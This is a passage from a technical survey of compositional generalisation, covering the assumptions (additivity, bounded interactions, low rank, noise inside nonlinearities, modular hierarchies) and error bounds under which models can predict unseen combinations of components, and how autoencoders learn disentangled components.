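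The model is then a sum of products of functions of Δ and functions of x′, and the rank conditions apply as before. Many familiar functions have this form. The function x² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ² has three products, and sin(x) = sin(x′)·cos(Δ) + cos(x′)·sin(Δ) has two. A function with a sudden change at a width of 50 generally does not have this form, and training data below 40 would not show the change. Netanyahu and colleagues also need a representation in which subtraction is meaningful, so the method does not apply to object categories.

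### Noise inside the nonlinearity

In the previous section, the functions z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂ + 5z₁z₂ were equal whenever one component was zero, so experiments that vary one component at a time could not distinguish them. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that such experiments can determine an interaction if the outcomes are random in a particular way. Their model, DExtrI, is

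Y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε)).

The first sum is additive. In the second, each gₖ is a nonlinear function applied to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and ε is a standard normal random number. Ordinary models instead add the noise to the final output.

Take the simplest case, Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), and suppose training contains only points where x₁ or x₂ is zero.

| Input | Median of Y | 84th percentile of Y |
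|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 |
| (1, 0) | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| (0, 1) | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| (1, 1), unseen | ? | ? |

The 84th percentile of ε is 1. At (0, 0), raising ε from its median to its 84th percentile increases Y from 1 to 2.72. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the median of Y by the same amount, so one unit of x₂ has the same effect as one unit of noise. At (1, 0), one unit of noise raises Y from 2.72 to 7.39. One unit of x₂ must do the same, so the median of Y at (1, 1) is 7.39. Adding the separate effects of x₁ and x₂ on the median would give only 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44.

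The calculation works only if the interaction part always rises with ε. In that case the 84th percentile of Y corresponds to the 84th percentile of ε, so we can read the effect of a given amount of noise from the spread of the outcomes. If Y were (x₁ + x₂ + ε)², the same outcome could come from a positive or a negative value inside the square, and the percentiles of Y would mix the two. Because the calculation uses percentiles, DExtrI has to learn the whole distribution of outcomes and not just the average.

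The general theorem also requires the functions gₖ to be sums of polynomials times exponentials, but not polynomials alone. Each interaction must involve at least two inputs, and no two interactions may involve the same set of inputs. The noise must be able to push the argument of each gₖ arbitrarily far in both directions, and if there are several interactions, it must grow at a different rate in each. Training on one active input at a time then determines the distribution of Y on the full product set. The networks in the experiments do not enforce all these conditions.

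Where the noise enters the process is an assumption about the system being studied. If the true process is x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂ with measurement error added at the end, experiments with only one nonzero input contain no information about the coefficient 5, because x₁x₂ is zero in all of them.

Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two laboratory datasets of how cancer cells respond to drugs. The models trained on single drugs and predicted the effects of combinations. The O'Neil dataset has 11,856 single-drug measurements of 38 drugs and 358,560 combination measurements. The ALMANAC dataset has about 1.36 million single-drug measurements of 101 drugs and 2.05 million combination measurements. The table gives the mean squared error in units of the variance of the single-drug responses.

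| Model | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Additive network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| Ordinary network | 2.519 | 0.807 |
| Linear regression | 1.759 | 0.869 |

DExtrI was clearly best on O'Neil. On ALMANAC the additive network was best, and even the ordinary network was slightly better than DExtrI. An error near 1 is large, since it is about equal to the variance of the single-drug responses. The results on the two collections suggest that the model captures some real drug interactions, but not that its assumptions hold for drugs in general.

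In a second test, the models predicted the error rate of a small neural network from five training settings, after training on 39 examples that each changed one setting. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though on some of them its margin over the additive network was small.

### Modules whose inputs have all occurred

So far, each component has influenced the output directly or through one interaction. Many processes have intermediate steps, each using only a few of the earlier results. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drawing a peacock eating rice after seeing peacocks and rice only separately. If the training data includes a picture of a chicken eating rice, that picture shows how a beak meets rice, and a picture of a peacock shows the tail.

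In this model, a text specifies general concepts such as "peacock", these determine more specific ones such as "beak", and so on down to the image. Every variable is a function of a few variables in the level above, its *parents*, plus independent noise. A module is one such function. A fit on seen combinations is also correct on a new one if, for every variable, some seen combination covers all the values that its parents can take under the new one. This seen combination may differ between variables.

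Li's exclusive-or example from the section on smoothness has the same structure. The first module computes p from x₁ and x₂, and the second computes the output from p and x₃. The input 100 is unseen, but it gives the first module x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, as the training input 101 does, and it gives the second module p = 1 and x₃ = 0, as the training input 010 does. Each module's input therefore occurs in training, although no single training input produces both.

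This restriction can determine a new pair of values, which a limit to two-way interactions cannot. "Peacock" and "rice" never occur together in training, but they interact only through the beak, which the peacock shares with the chicken. If the peacock's beak were unlike any other, the condition would fail. The condition is easier to meet when modules have few parents, because a module with two parents of 10 values each has at most 100 input combinations, while one with five has up to 100,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An additive module, for instance, could handle two inputs that had never occurred together.

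The structure is useful only if the model has the right intermediate variables. Kong, Xie and colleagues prove that images paired with texts can determine these variables, but only under strong assumptions, including that an image contains full information about every concept and that concepts on the same level do not directly influence each other.

They also used the idea to modify Stable Diffusion v1.5, which produces images by removing noise in steps. Early steps receive the whole text and later steps receive more of the descriptions of its parts, while a penalty during training discourages the parts from affecting the same regions. On 1,065 detailed prompts, the score rose from 63.18 to 79.28. The new version also had a different text encoder and additional training data, so the hierarchy accounts for only part of the gain. Without the penalty, the scores for objects and relations rose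 slightly while two others fell by two to three points. These scores measure how closely an image follows a complicated text, while the theorem concerns the narrower problem of combinations missing from training.

### Sequence models with limited capacity

In a sequence of words or numbers, the components are the *tokens*, the items at each position. Ahuja and Mansouri study four types of sequence network, each small enough that its architecture acts as the restriction. The true function must come from the same restricted type as the network.

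The simplest type is a deep set, which applies the same function ψ to every token, adds the results and passes the total through a final layer. Multiplication of positive numbers has this form, with the logarithm as ψ and the exponential as the final layer. If the final layer is a weighted sum followed by a fixed one-to-one function, two networks with equal outputs must have equal weighted sums. Each weighted sum is additive across tokens, so networks that agree on the training data also agree on unseen combinations if every token value occurs in training and the tokens can vary independently in some region.

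Sharing ψ between positions also makes the model correct on sequences longer than those in training. In an ordinary additive function, we can add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing the total. Here, adding a constant to ψ would change all T terms and shift the total by T times that constant, so the constant must be zero.

Unlike Wiedemer and colleagues, Ahuja and Mansouri do not always need to know the final function. They allow any smooth function with a smooth inverse, provided that the values of the true ψ for two tokens fill the entire space of possible pairs.

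The restricted version of a transformer averages ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the tokens xⱼ up to the current token xᵢ. Every pair of token values must now occur in training. New groups of three or more tokens are then predictable, but new pairs are not, as with two-way interactions. This version also omits softmax, which makes the token weights sum to 1 in standard transformers. The theorems for two types of recurrent network, which update a stored state with each token, require the input, state and output to have the same size and the weight matrices to be invertible.

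In the experiments, each sequence had 10 tokens of 20 numbers between 0 and 1. For each of the 20 positions within a token, the sum over the 10 tokens had to be within 0.5 of its average value. Fewer than one in a million sequences drawn at random from the full product set satisfy this constraint. Any two tokens could still take any pair of values, because the other eight could compensate. On sequences that violated the constraint, the average squared errors were between 0.08 and 5.92 millionths for all four network types. A randomly chosen network of the same type generated the labels, so the assumption about the true function held by construction.

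### Choosing a restriction

The choice of restriction depends first on what we know about the process and then on which combinations we have. If two plausible restrictions both fit the training data but disagree about an unseen combination, that combination is a good one to measure next. In the table of rank 2, for example, measuring the missing cell would distinguish 10 from the additive answers.

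| Restriction | What we must know | What training must contain | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Components contribute separately | For two components, a connected graph of combinations | Occlusion, reflections |
| Order at most n | Scales on which interactions are polynomials of degree n | A connected support with a region where everything varies independently | Interactions that switch on and off |
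| Known rule | How the parts combine, including parts that never met | Every part of each component's result, visible at least once | Language, where we do not know the rule |
| Chosen interactions between probabilities | Which attributes interact | Every interacting group and all its subsets | Attributes that make some states impossible |
| Low rank | How many products the function needs | Three of four blocks, the first with full rank | Interactions that appear only in the missing block |
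| Noise inside the nonlinearity | Noise acts before a rising function | Each input varied alone, with many outcomes | Measurement error added at the end |
| Hierarchy of modules | Which variables feed which module | Each module's inputs, possibly in different examples | Modules with many parents |
| Restricted sequence model | The type of network that fits the true function | Every token value, or every pair for transformers | Networks with spare capacity |

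## When the fit is only approximate

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the model equals the true function on the seen combinations, but trained networks only come close. If the model is within ε of the true function at every seen combination, how wrong can it be at an unseen one?

If a class is closed under differences, the model's error e is also a member. At an unseen combination, e can therefore be as large as any member of the class can be while staying between −ε and ε on the support. This limit depends heavily on the class.

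### Additive functions

In the two-by-two table, the additive rule gives an error of e(a1, b0) + e(a0, b1) − e(a0, b0) in the missing cell, which is at most 3ε in size. With ε = 0.1, a model that returns 0.9, 2.1 and 3.1 for the cells whose true values are 1, 2 and 3 predicts 4.3 for the fourth cell, where the true value is 4.

Errors add up along a chain, so a longer chain allows a larger error. The three-by-three table needed five seen cells to reach its top right corner, which allows an error of 5ε. On the narrow band around the diagonal, the chain to (0, 1) had at least 11 values, so it allows 11ε, while an L-shaped support allows only 3ε. If several chains lead to the same cell, the shortest one limits the error.

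For any number of components, an additive prediction is a weighted sum of the values at seen combinations, and its error is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose there are three components, each with the values 0 and 1. If training contains 000, 100, 010 and 001, the prediction for 111 has the weights −2, 1, 1 and 1, so its error can reach 5ε. If training instead contains 000, 011, 101 and 110, which is the same number of combinations, the weights are −½, ½, ½ and ½, and the error is at most 2ε.

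### When only the average error is small

Training usually minimises an average error, which can hide a large error on a rare combination. Suppose 1 per cent of the training examples show the cell worth 1, and the rest are split equally between the cells worth 2 and 3. An additive model that is exact on the two common cells but predicts 2 instead of 1 for the rare one has a mean squared error of only 0.01. The error on the rare cell makes it predict 3 instead of 4 for the missing cell. If all four cells are equally common in testing, its mean squared error is 0.5, 50 times as large.

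Dong and Ma bound this growth for additive functions of two components. Take the graph of seen combinations and weight each edge by the frequency of its combination in training. A number λ₂ between 0 and 1 measures how well the graph holds together. It is 0 if the graph falls into separate pieces and 1 if the two components are independent in training. Then

test error ≤ (2/λ₂) × r × training error,

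where both errors are mean squares and r is the largest ratio between a component value's frequency in testing and its frequency in training. The proof writes the error as u(a) + v(b). Its mean square is a quadratic expression in the values of u and v, and λ₂ is, after rescaling by the frequencies, the smallest size this expression can have. The proof leaves out the one change that has no effect, which is to add a constant to u and subtract it from v.

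| Training frequencies of the three seen cells | λ₂ | Bound on the growth | Largest possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1%, 49.5%, 49.5% | 0.02 | 102 | 50.5 |

Both rows have the same connected graph, so an exact fit determines the unseen cell in either case. How reliably a small average error determines that cell depends on the frequencies.

For numerical components, Dong and Ma need a condition on the covariance of the inputs. Each of the d components is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix in training. If every pair of components has a Gaussian distribution and each component has the same distribution in training and testing, the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most d/λ_min from training to testing. For two components with correlation ρ, this bound is 2/(1 − |ρ|), which is 20 for ρ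 = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.99. The bound is infinite when the two components are always equal, as on the bare diagonal.

The error x₁ − x₂ reaches this limit. At ρ = 0.9 its mean square is 0.2 in training and 4 in a test where x₂ = −x₁. For two components, however, this theorem covers only combinations that are rare in training, because a two-dimensional Gaussian with ρ below 1 gives every region of the plane some probability. The theorem about tables also covers combinations that are missing from training.

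A variant allows two components, each made up of several numbers, and its bound is 2/λ_min. Dong and Ma tested this case with true functions that were additive. A sum of two small networks had a mean squared error of 0.00100 in training and 0.00118 under the new distribution. For a single larger network, the error rose from 0.00105 to 0.01235.

The test error can also be bounded when the true function is only roughly additive. Let τ be the largest possible growth, and let δ be the mean squared distance between the true function and some additive function, with the training and test distributions weighted equally. Then the test error is at most (8τ + 4)·δ + 4τ × the training error. For the table with equal frequencies, τ = 3, so if δ and the training error are both 0.001, the test error is at most 0.04. Training data alone can't determine δ, because half of the average is over the test distribution.

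### Interactions

For interactions of order at most 2, the four-corner calculation gives the coefficient c of z₁z₂ by dividing a sum of four readings by the area of a seen rectangle. If the rectangle is a square of side s, errors of up to ε in each reading can change c by as much as 4ε/s². With ε = 0.01, this is 0.04 for s = 1 but 4 for s = 0.1.

Suppose training covers the two axes and a square of side 0.1 centred at the origin. An exact fit on this support determines c. But if the true c is 3 and the fit is only accurate to within 0.01, the model's c can be anything from −1 to 7, and its prediction at (1, 1) can be wrong by about 4.

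Higher degrees allow larger errors outside the fitted range. If a polynomial of degree n in one variable stays between −ε and ε on [−1, 1], its largest possible value at a point x above 1 is ε·Tₙ(x), where Tₙ is the nth Chebyshev polynomial. On [−1, 1], Tₙ(x) = cos(n·arccos x), so T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x.

| Degree n | Growth at x = 1.1 | Growth at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 | 7 |
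| 3 | 2.02 | 26 |
| 10 | 42.2 | 262,087 |

No polynomial of degree at most n does worse. If such a polynomial p stayed between −1 and 1 on the interval but exceeded Tₙ at some x₀ above 1, we could scale it down to equal Tₙ at x₀. The scaled p would lie strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval, where Tₙ alternates between 1 and −1 at n + 1 points. Their difference would therefore change sign n times on the interval and also be zero at x₀. It would have at least n + 1 zeros, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n.

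We can apply this to two components that range from 0 to 2, with at least one of them at most 1 in training. Let e be the error of a model whose interactions have order at most n. The difference D(z₂) = e(2, z₂) − e(1, z₂) is a polynomial in z₂ of degree at most n − 1, because the part of e that depends on z₂ alone cancels. For z₂ from 0 to 1, |D(z₂)| is at most 2ε because both points are seen. Rescaling this interval to [−1, 1] moves z₂ = 2 to 3, so |D(2)| is at most 2ε·Tₙ₋₁(3). Since (1, 2) is a seen combination, the error at (2, 2) is at most ε + 2ε·Tₙ₋₁(3).

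| Order at most | Limit on the error at (2, 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3ε |
| 2 | 7ε |
| 3 | 35ε |
| 4 | 199ε |

These limits can be lowered. For order 2, a different choice of seen cells lowers the limit from 7ε to 5ε. But exponential growth with the order is unavoidable, because a product of two Chebyshev polynomials, one for each component, has a much larger error at (2, 2) than anywhere on the support. The error at (2, 2) is 17 times the largest error on the support for order 4, and 3,363 times for order 10.

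### Computing the growth in advance

If a model is a weighted sum of a fixed list of functions, we can compute the worst-case growth in its error from the training region to a new region without any outputs. Wei and colleagues form two matrices of average products of these functions, one over each region. If the model's error is also a weighted sum of these functions, the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair equals the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error on the new region to that on the training region.

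For straight lines fitted on [0, 1] and tested on [1, 2], this ratio is 13.9, and for quadratics it is 254. A general formula for polynomials that uses only the sizes of the regions gives 32 and 8,192. In the experiments on phase transitions, Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalue stayed at a nearly constant multiple of the observed growth. They also tested Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and found that the estimates had the right shape but were too small to serve as a bound.

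The general formula comes from *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024). The paper shows that, under mild conditions, a small training error for polynomials of fixed degree on continuous inputs limits the error in other regions, even those that do not overlap the training region. This fails for inputs that can take only two values, as with the term c·ab in the two-by-two table.

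The largest eigenvalue gives the growth of the worst possible error, and typical errors may grow much less. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, derive the same kind of eigenvalue bound and add a probabilistic one, which treats every direction of error as equally likely. Under that assumption, the average growth in the example is 7 for lines and 85 for quadratics. The assumption is reasonable if the error comes from independent noise in a least-squares fit, but not if the true function lies slightly outside the class.

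Hay and Sharon also use outside knowledge to reduce the error. Suppose we know that a rough physical simulation is within δ of the truth on the new region. They replace the model with the nearest function within δ of the simulation, and prove that this never increases the error on that region.

### Analytic functions

An analytic function equals a power series around every point. Networks with smooth standard activations such as tanh are analytic, because sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. Networks of rectified linear units are not analytic.

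By the identity theorem, two analytic functions on a connected domain are equal everywhere if they are equal on any open set, however small. Their difference is zero on that set, so all its derivatives are zero there, and its power series around each point in the set is zero too. The series around points near the set's edge also converge to the difference just outside the set, so the region where the difference is zero keeps extending until it fills the domain.

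So if the true function is analytic and a tanh network matches it exactly on a small box of combinations, the network is right on every combination, however the components interact. The two separate blocks, which were not enough for smooth additive functions, are enough here, but the two axes are still not enough because they contain no open set.

No finite training set contains an open set either, and a network can be nearly exact without being right. Take the L-shaped support again and add one tanh unit to a correct network:

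50·[1 + tanh(30·(z₁ + z₂ − 3.5))].

On the support, z₁ + z₂ is at most 3 and the added term is less than 10⁻¹¹. At (2, 2) the term is almost exactly 100. At points on the support where the true output is near 3, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the term away, so the two networks' computed outputs are identical.

Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that, in general, knowing an analytic function to within ε on a set implies "no bounds whatsoever" on its values elsewhere. If the function's size in the complex plane is also limited, the error at a point outside the set is at most ε^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the point. This bound assumes the functions are scaled so that no two within the limit differ by more than 1.

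The loss of precision can be extreme, though. Suppose a function is analytic and bounded in a long strip of the complex plane that extends one unit to either side of the real line, and we know its values at one end of the strip. To get three correct digits at a distance of 2π from that end, we need about 45,000 correct digits at the end itself. The strip for the added tanh unit is much narrower, because tanh(30u) becomes infinite at u = iπ/60, about 0.05 from the real line. A guarantee for tanh networks would therefore need at least a limit on the weights and more precision than training reaches.

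Extrapolation is more accurate close to the data. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, consider a function of one variable that is analytic and bounded in an ellipse around [−1, 1] and known on that interval with errors of up to ε. The best possible error beyond 1 shrinks like ε^α, apart from slowly varying factors, where α falls from 1 at the end of the interval to 0 at the edge of the ellipse. For 1/(1 + x²), the edge is at about 1.41, and α at x = 1.2 is about 0.29. Knowing this function to six digits on the interval therefore gives fewer than two correct digits at x = 1.2.

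A least-squares polynomial achieves this rate if its degree is low enough. Raising the degree reduces the error from cutting off the series, but amplifies the errors in the data exponentially, as the Chebyshev factors do. Demanet and Townsend prove that no method has a better rate. More samples help only if the errors are random and average out.

Kalavasis and colleagues fitted sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), which is analytic, on a rectangle with x from 0 to 1 and y from −1 to 1. A polynomial of degree 20 continued the pattern well beyond the rectangle, but a six-layer network of rectified linear units failed to do so.

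### Where error bounds are missing

The low-rank theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues allows for errors, but how much they grow depends on the true function. If the seen cells are 1, 2 and 3, a product function gives 2 × 3 / 1 = 6 for the fourth, and errors of 0.01 in the seen cells raise this to at most 6.11. If the first cell is 0.1 instead of 1, the true answer is 60 and the same errors can raise it to 67.2, because the calculation divides by the first cell, which is now small.

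A hierarchy of modules passes errors from one step to the next. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that if the modules have limited steepness and their errors on the tested expressions are small, then errors on unseen expressions of limited depth are small too. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, even on the slightly wrong inputs it receives, and multiplies earlier errors by at most L. After five steps, the total error is at most 5ε for L = 1 and 31ε for L = 2.

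Other guarantees still cover only exact agreement. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove one for a model that must also learn the components. Šola and colleagues prove another that uses the growth rates of noise terms to distinguish several interactions. A finite sample contains few outcomes extreme enough to show these rates.

One can also assume nothing about the function and only limit the loss. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) does this for robots that carry out instructions made of several subtasks. Its bound has one term for subtasks missing from training and another for new combinations of known subtasks. The second term can remain large even when every subtask occurs in training, so a low training loss does not guarantee success.

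Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem for a known composition rule does not cover approximate fits either. Its proof uses the slopes of the true function, and a small error in the values does not limit the error in the slopes. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000z) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Even so, when the paper's compositional sprite network was trained with one sprite always in its base form, its mean squared error over all combinations was only 1.8 times its error on the seen ones.

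## When the components have to be learned from data

In most of the results so far, the model receives the component values directly. A network that receives only images has to infer them. So does a network that receives text, because the input gives the words but not who did what to whom. The network must recover the components correctly on the seen data and continue to do so in new combinations.

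The usual tool is an *autoencoder*, an encoder and a decoder trained together to reduce the difference between each image and its reconstruction. The code passed between them is divided into slots. We want a *disentangled representation*, in which each slot corresponds to exactly one true component, up to reordering the components and relabelling the values within each.

Perfect reconstruction does not ensure that each slot holds a single component. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are also its two components. An encoder could store w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. The decoder can still return the exact image, as w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, but each slot mixes both components, so exchanging slots between seen images does not exchange their components. For example, combining w₁ from the image (1, 0) with w₂ from the image (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), although 0.5 occurs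 in neither image.

Captions or hand-drawn outlines can identify the components for a network. Without them, another constraint is needed to rule out the mixed code, and the theorems below place that constraint on the decoder.

### Telling components apart by how they interact

A car can move without disturbing the street or the people around it, but moving only its front half destroys the car. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues generalise this into the principle that parts of the same component interact in more complex ways than parts of different components, and they call it *interaction asymmetry*.

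The formal version requires that, for some n, any two different components have interaction of order at most n. However we split a component's variables into two groups, the interaction between the groups must exceed order n at every combination. A component with a single variable cannot be split, so its own derivative of order n + 1 must instead be nonzero in at least one output.

The two-number image has no such asymmetry for n = 1, because both outputs are linear. Now let the image contain two more numbers, z₁² and z₂². The true decoder is still additive. In terms of the mixed code, however,

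z₁² = (w₁ + w₂)² = w₁² + 2w₁w₂ + w₂²,

and an additive decoder cannot produce the product 2w₁w₂. An additive model that reconstructs these images therefore cannot be using the mixed code.

If the decoder may also contain products of degree 2, the mixed code fits again. To rule it out, the image would need outputs such as z₁³ and z₂³, because (w₁ + w₂)³ contains the degree-3 cross terms 3w₁²w₂ and 3w₁w₂². So a decoder flexible enough to draw reflections can separate the components only if each one is more complex internally.

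The proof for n = 1 is short when there are two components with one variable each. Let f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) be the true decoder, and write the true components as functions of the learned code, z₁ = v₁(w) and z₂ = v₂(w). Since the model reconstructs the images, its decoder equals f₁(v₁(w)) + f₂(v₂(w)). It is also additive in w₁ and w₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero:

0 = Σₖ [fₖ″ · (∂vₖ/∂w₁)(∂vₖ/∂w₂) + fₖ′ · ∂²vₖ/∂w₁∂w₂].

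Here fₖ′ and fₖ″ are lists with one entry per output. The theorem assumes *sufficient independence*, which here means that the four lists cannot cancel one another in such a sum, so every term must be zero. Since fₖ″ is not zero, the product (∂vₖ/∂w₁)(∂vₖ/∂w₂) must be zero, so near any point each true component depends on only one slot. The two components cannot depend on the same slot, because the code would then lose information.

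Theorem 4.3 of Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues extends this to components with several variables and to n = 0, 1 and 2. It also assumes that the asymmetry holds for every invertible linear change of the variables within a component. This rules out a component that is really two, such as one with variables a and b and outputs (a + b)² and (a − b)². These variables seem to interact, but in terms of s = a + b and t = a − b the outputs are s² and t².

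The model must reconstruct all the seen images through a smooth decoder with a smooth inverse, and its slots may interact only up to order n on the codes of those images. The training support must again be regularly closed and path-connected. Without path-connectedness, a slot could hold the first sprite in one region and the second sprite in another. The support must also satisfy *aligned-connectedness*, which lets the proof extend a result about the neighbourhood of each point to the whole support. In the C-shaped region from the section on interactions, which lacks this property, a slot could store z₁ on a stretched scale in the upper arm but not in the lower one. The slot would depend on z₁ alone near every point, but no single relabelling would be right for both arms.

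The representation is therefore disentangled on the seen combinations. This extends to the unseen ones only if the decoder obeys the bound on interactions there too, as the theorem on unseen combinations in the earlier section requires.

### Restricting the decoder by design or by penalty

The direct way to impose a restriction is to build it into the architecture, with one network per slot and a learned coefficient for each product, as in the section on interactions. Such models are difficult to train, and n is usually unknown. If n is too low, the decoder cannot reconstruct the images, and if it is too high, the decoder may permit a mixed code.

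The networks described earlier that separate a scene into objects use a function called softmax to divide each pixel among the slots. Softmax handles overlap but makes the slots interact. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, replace it with a sigmoid, which maps each slot's score for a pixel to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other slots. This makes the decoder exactly additive, but it can no longer draw one object hiding another.

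The alternative is to train a general network with a penalty on interactions between slots. Penalising the mixed derivatives directly takes too much computation for images, because gradient descent has to differentiate them again.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues found a cheaper substitute in the transformer, a network in which slots can influence a pixel only through *attention*. Each pixel assigns every slot a weight, the weights total 1, and the pixel's colour depends on the weighted sum of the slots' contents. If a slot's weight is zero, a small change in that slot leaves the pixel unchanged. The penalty for a pixel l is the sum of the products of its weights,

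Σ Aₗⱼ·Aₗₖ over all pairs of slots j < k.

With three slots, the weights (1, 0, 0) give a penalty of 0, the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) give 0.16, and three equal weights give 0.33. The penalty adds almost no computation because the network already computes these weights.

The penalty only approximates what the theorem requires. It pushes each pixel towards a single slot, which is order 0, whatever the true order is. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues only conjecture that it also limits interactions of order 2 and above. They also computed it only on the codes of seen images, so it does not directly limit what the decoder does with new combinations of slots.

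The model needed a second penalty because nobody knows in advance how many numbers the components require. The code therefore has more numbers than necessary, and one object can spread over several slots. A variational autoencoder penalises the information that each number in the code carries, so the network tends to leave the surplus numbers unused.

They tested the two penalties on Sprites, with two to four objects on a black background, and on CLEVR6, with two to six rendered solids that cast shadows and reflect one another. They measured disentanglement with two scores. The first assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most and compares this grouping with the true objects. The second measures how exclusively each pixel depends on its strongest slot. Both scores have a maximum of 100, and the figures are averages over three runs.

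| Encoder, decoder and penalties | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: exclusivity | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, attention penalty | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformers, information penalty | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, separate decoding | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

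The last row describes a widely used design. Its encoder uses Slot Attention, a module in which slots compete for parts of the image, and its decoder draws each slot separately, then combines the results by softmax.

Most of the improvement came from the information penalty. Adding the attention penalty raised exclusivity by a few more points, but the attention penalty alone made results on CLEVR6 worse, and they varied widely between runs. On CLEVR6, separate decoding scored high on exclusivity partly because its decoder failed to draw the reflections. The transformer with both penalties drew them while removing most of the other interactions.

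These scores all measure disentanglement. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues did not test performance on unseen combinations, and a disentangled code on seen combinations does not guarantee good performance on unseen ones.

### A correct decoder with a wrong encoder

Suppose training has produced a disentangled code and an additive decoder. The results on additive functions then imply that the decoder draws every unseen combination correctly if it receives the right code. But the encoder has to supply that code, and it has been trained only on images of seen combinations.

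Take the support of the bump example, in which at least one of the two components is at most 1. Let the image again be the pair (z₁, z₂), and let the decoder return its code unchanged, which is correct everywhere. The encoder receives an image (x₁, x₂) and returns

(x₁ + 10·b(x₁)·b(x₂), x₂),

where b is the smooth bump function that is zero up to 1. The bump term vanishes on all the training images, so the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly and each slot holds the right component. Given the unseen image (2, 2), however, the encoder returns (3.35, 2), and the reconstruction is wrong too.

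Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues correct such encoders by using the decoder to make new training images. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Encode two seen images.
2. Build a new code by choosing each slot at random from one of the two.
3. Decode the new code into an image, which may show an unseen combination.
4. Encode that image and penalise the squared distance between the result and the code from step 2.

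This penalty is called the *compositional consistency loss*. In the example, combining the first slot of the seen image (2, 1) with the second slot of the seen image (1, 2) gives the code (2, 2). The decoder draws the right image, but the encoder maps that image to (3.35, 2), so the penalty is 1.35², or about 1.8. Because every component value occurs in training, the recombined codes can cover the full product set.

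"Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning" proves that an autoencoder with an additive decoder is correct on every combination of components if its reconstruction error and consistency loss are both zero. The theorem assumes that the training support is convex and that each pixel depends on at most one component at a time. The second assumption excludes occlusion, and the paper's test images contained no overlapping sprites.

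Each image showed two sprites with similar positions, sizes, colours and shapes, apart from a horizontal shift that kept them from overlapping. The support was therefore a band around a diagonal. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues started from a standard Slot Attention network and added one change at a time. The scores are R² values on unseen combinations, where 1 is perfect. On seen combinations, every score was 0.99.

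| Network | Recovering the components | Reconstructing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With a fixed starting point as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone barely helped because the encoder failed on unseen combinations. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues checked this by taking the slots for each object from seen images, where the encoder was reliable, and decoding them together. The additive decoder drew the unseen combinations well, and the standard one did not. Removing the randomness from Slot Attention's starting slots matters because otherwise encoding the same image twice gives different codes, and the target of the consistency loss keeps changing.

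Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues looked at the results and averaged only the runs that had separated the objects on the seen data. These averages show how well a disentangled code carries over to new combinations, but not how often training finds one.

Networks trained without the consistency loss needed a wide band of training combinations to do well on the rest, but networks trained with it did well even when the band was narrowest. The loss could not make up for values missing from the training data. When no training sprite had a colour from a certain range, reconstruction failed for those colours, and the errors spread to the unseen combinations. With three or four objects, the loss was harder to reduce and reconstructions of unseen combinations got worse, but they were generally still better than without the loss. Random recombination can also produce nonsense, such as a scene with two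 backgrounds. The extra computation lengthened training by at most 28 per cent.

### Why it is harder to restrict the encoder

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that restricting the encoder directly is generally infeasible for images, though it would be simpler if the decoder only serves to train the encoder.

An additive decoder f satisfies ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0 at every code. This condition involves only the axes of the code, which are the same everywhere. We also know at which codes to check it, because the unseen codes are recombinations of seen ones.

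We can find the corresponding condition for an encoder g by differentiating the equation g(f(z)) = z twice, once in z₁ and once in z₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the directions in which the pixels change when z₁ and z₂ change, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of one of the encoder's outputs. Since the mixed derivatives of f are zero, what remains is

d₁ᵀ·H·d₂ = 0.

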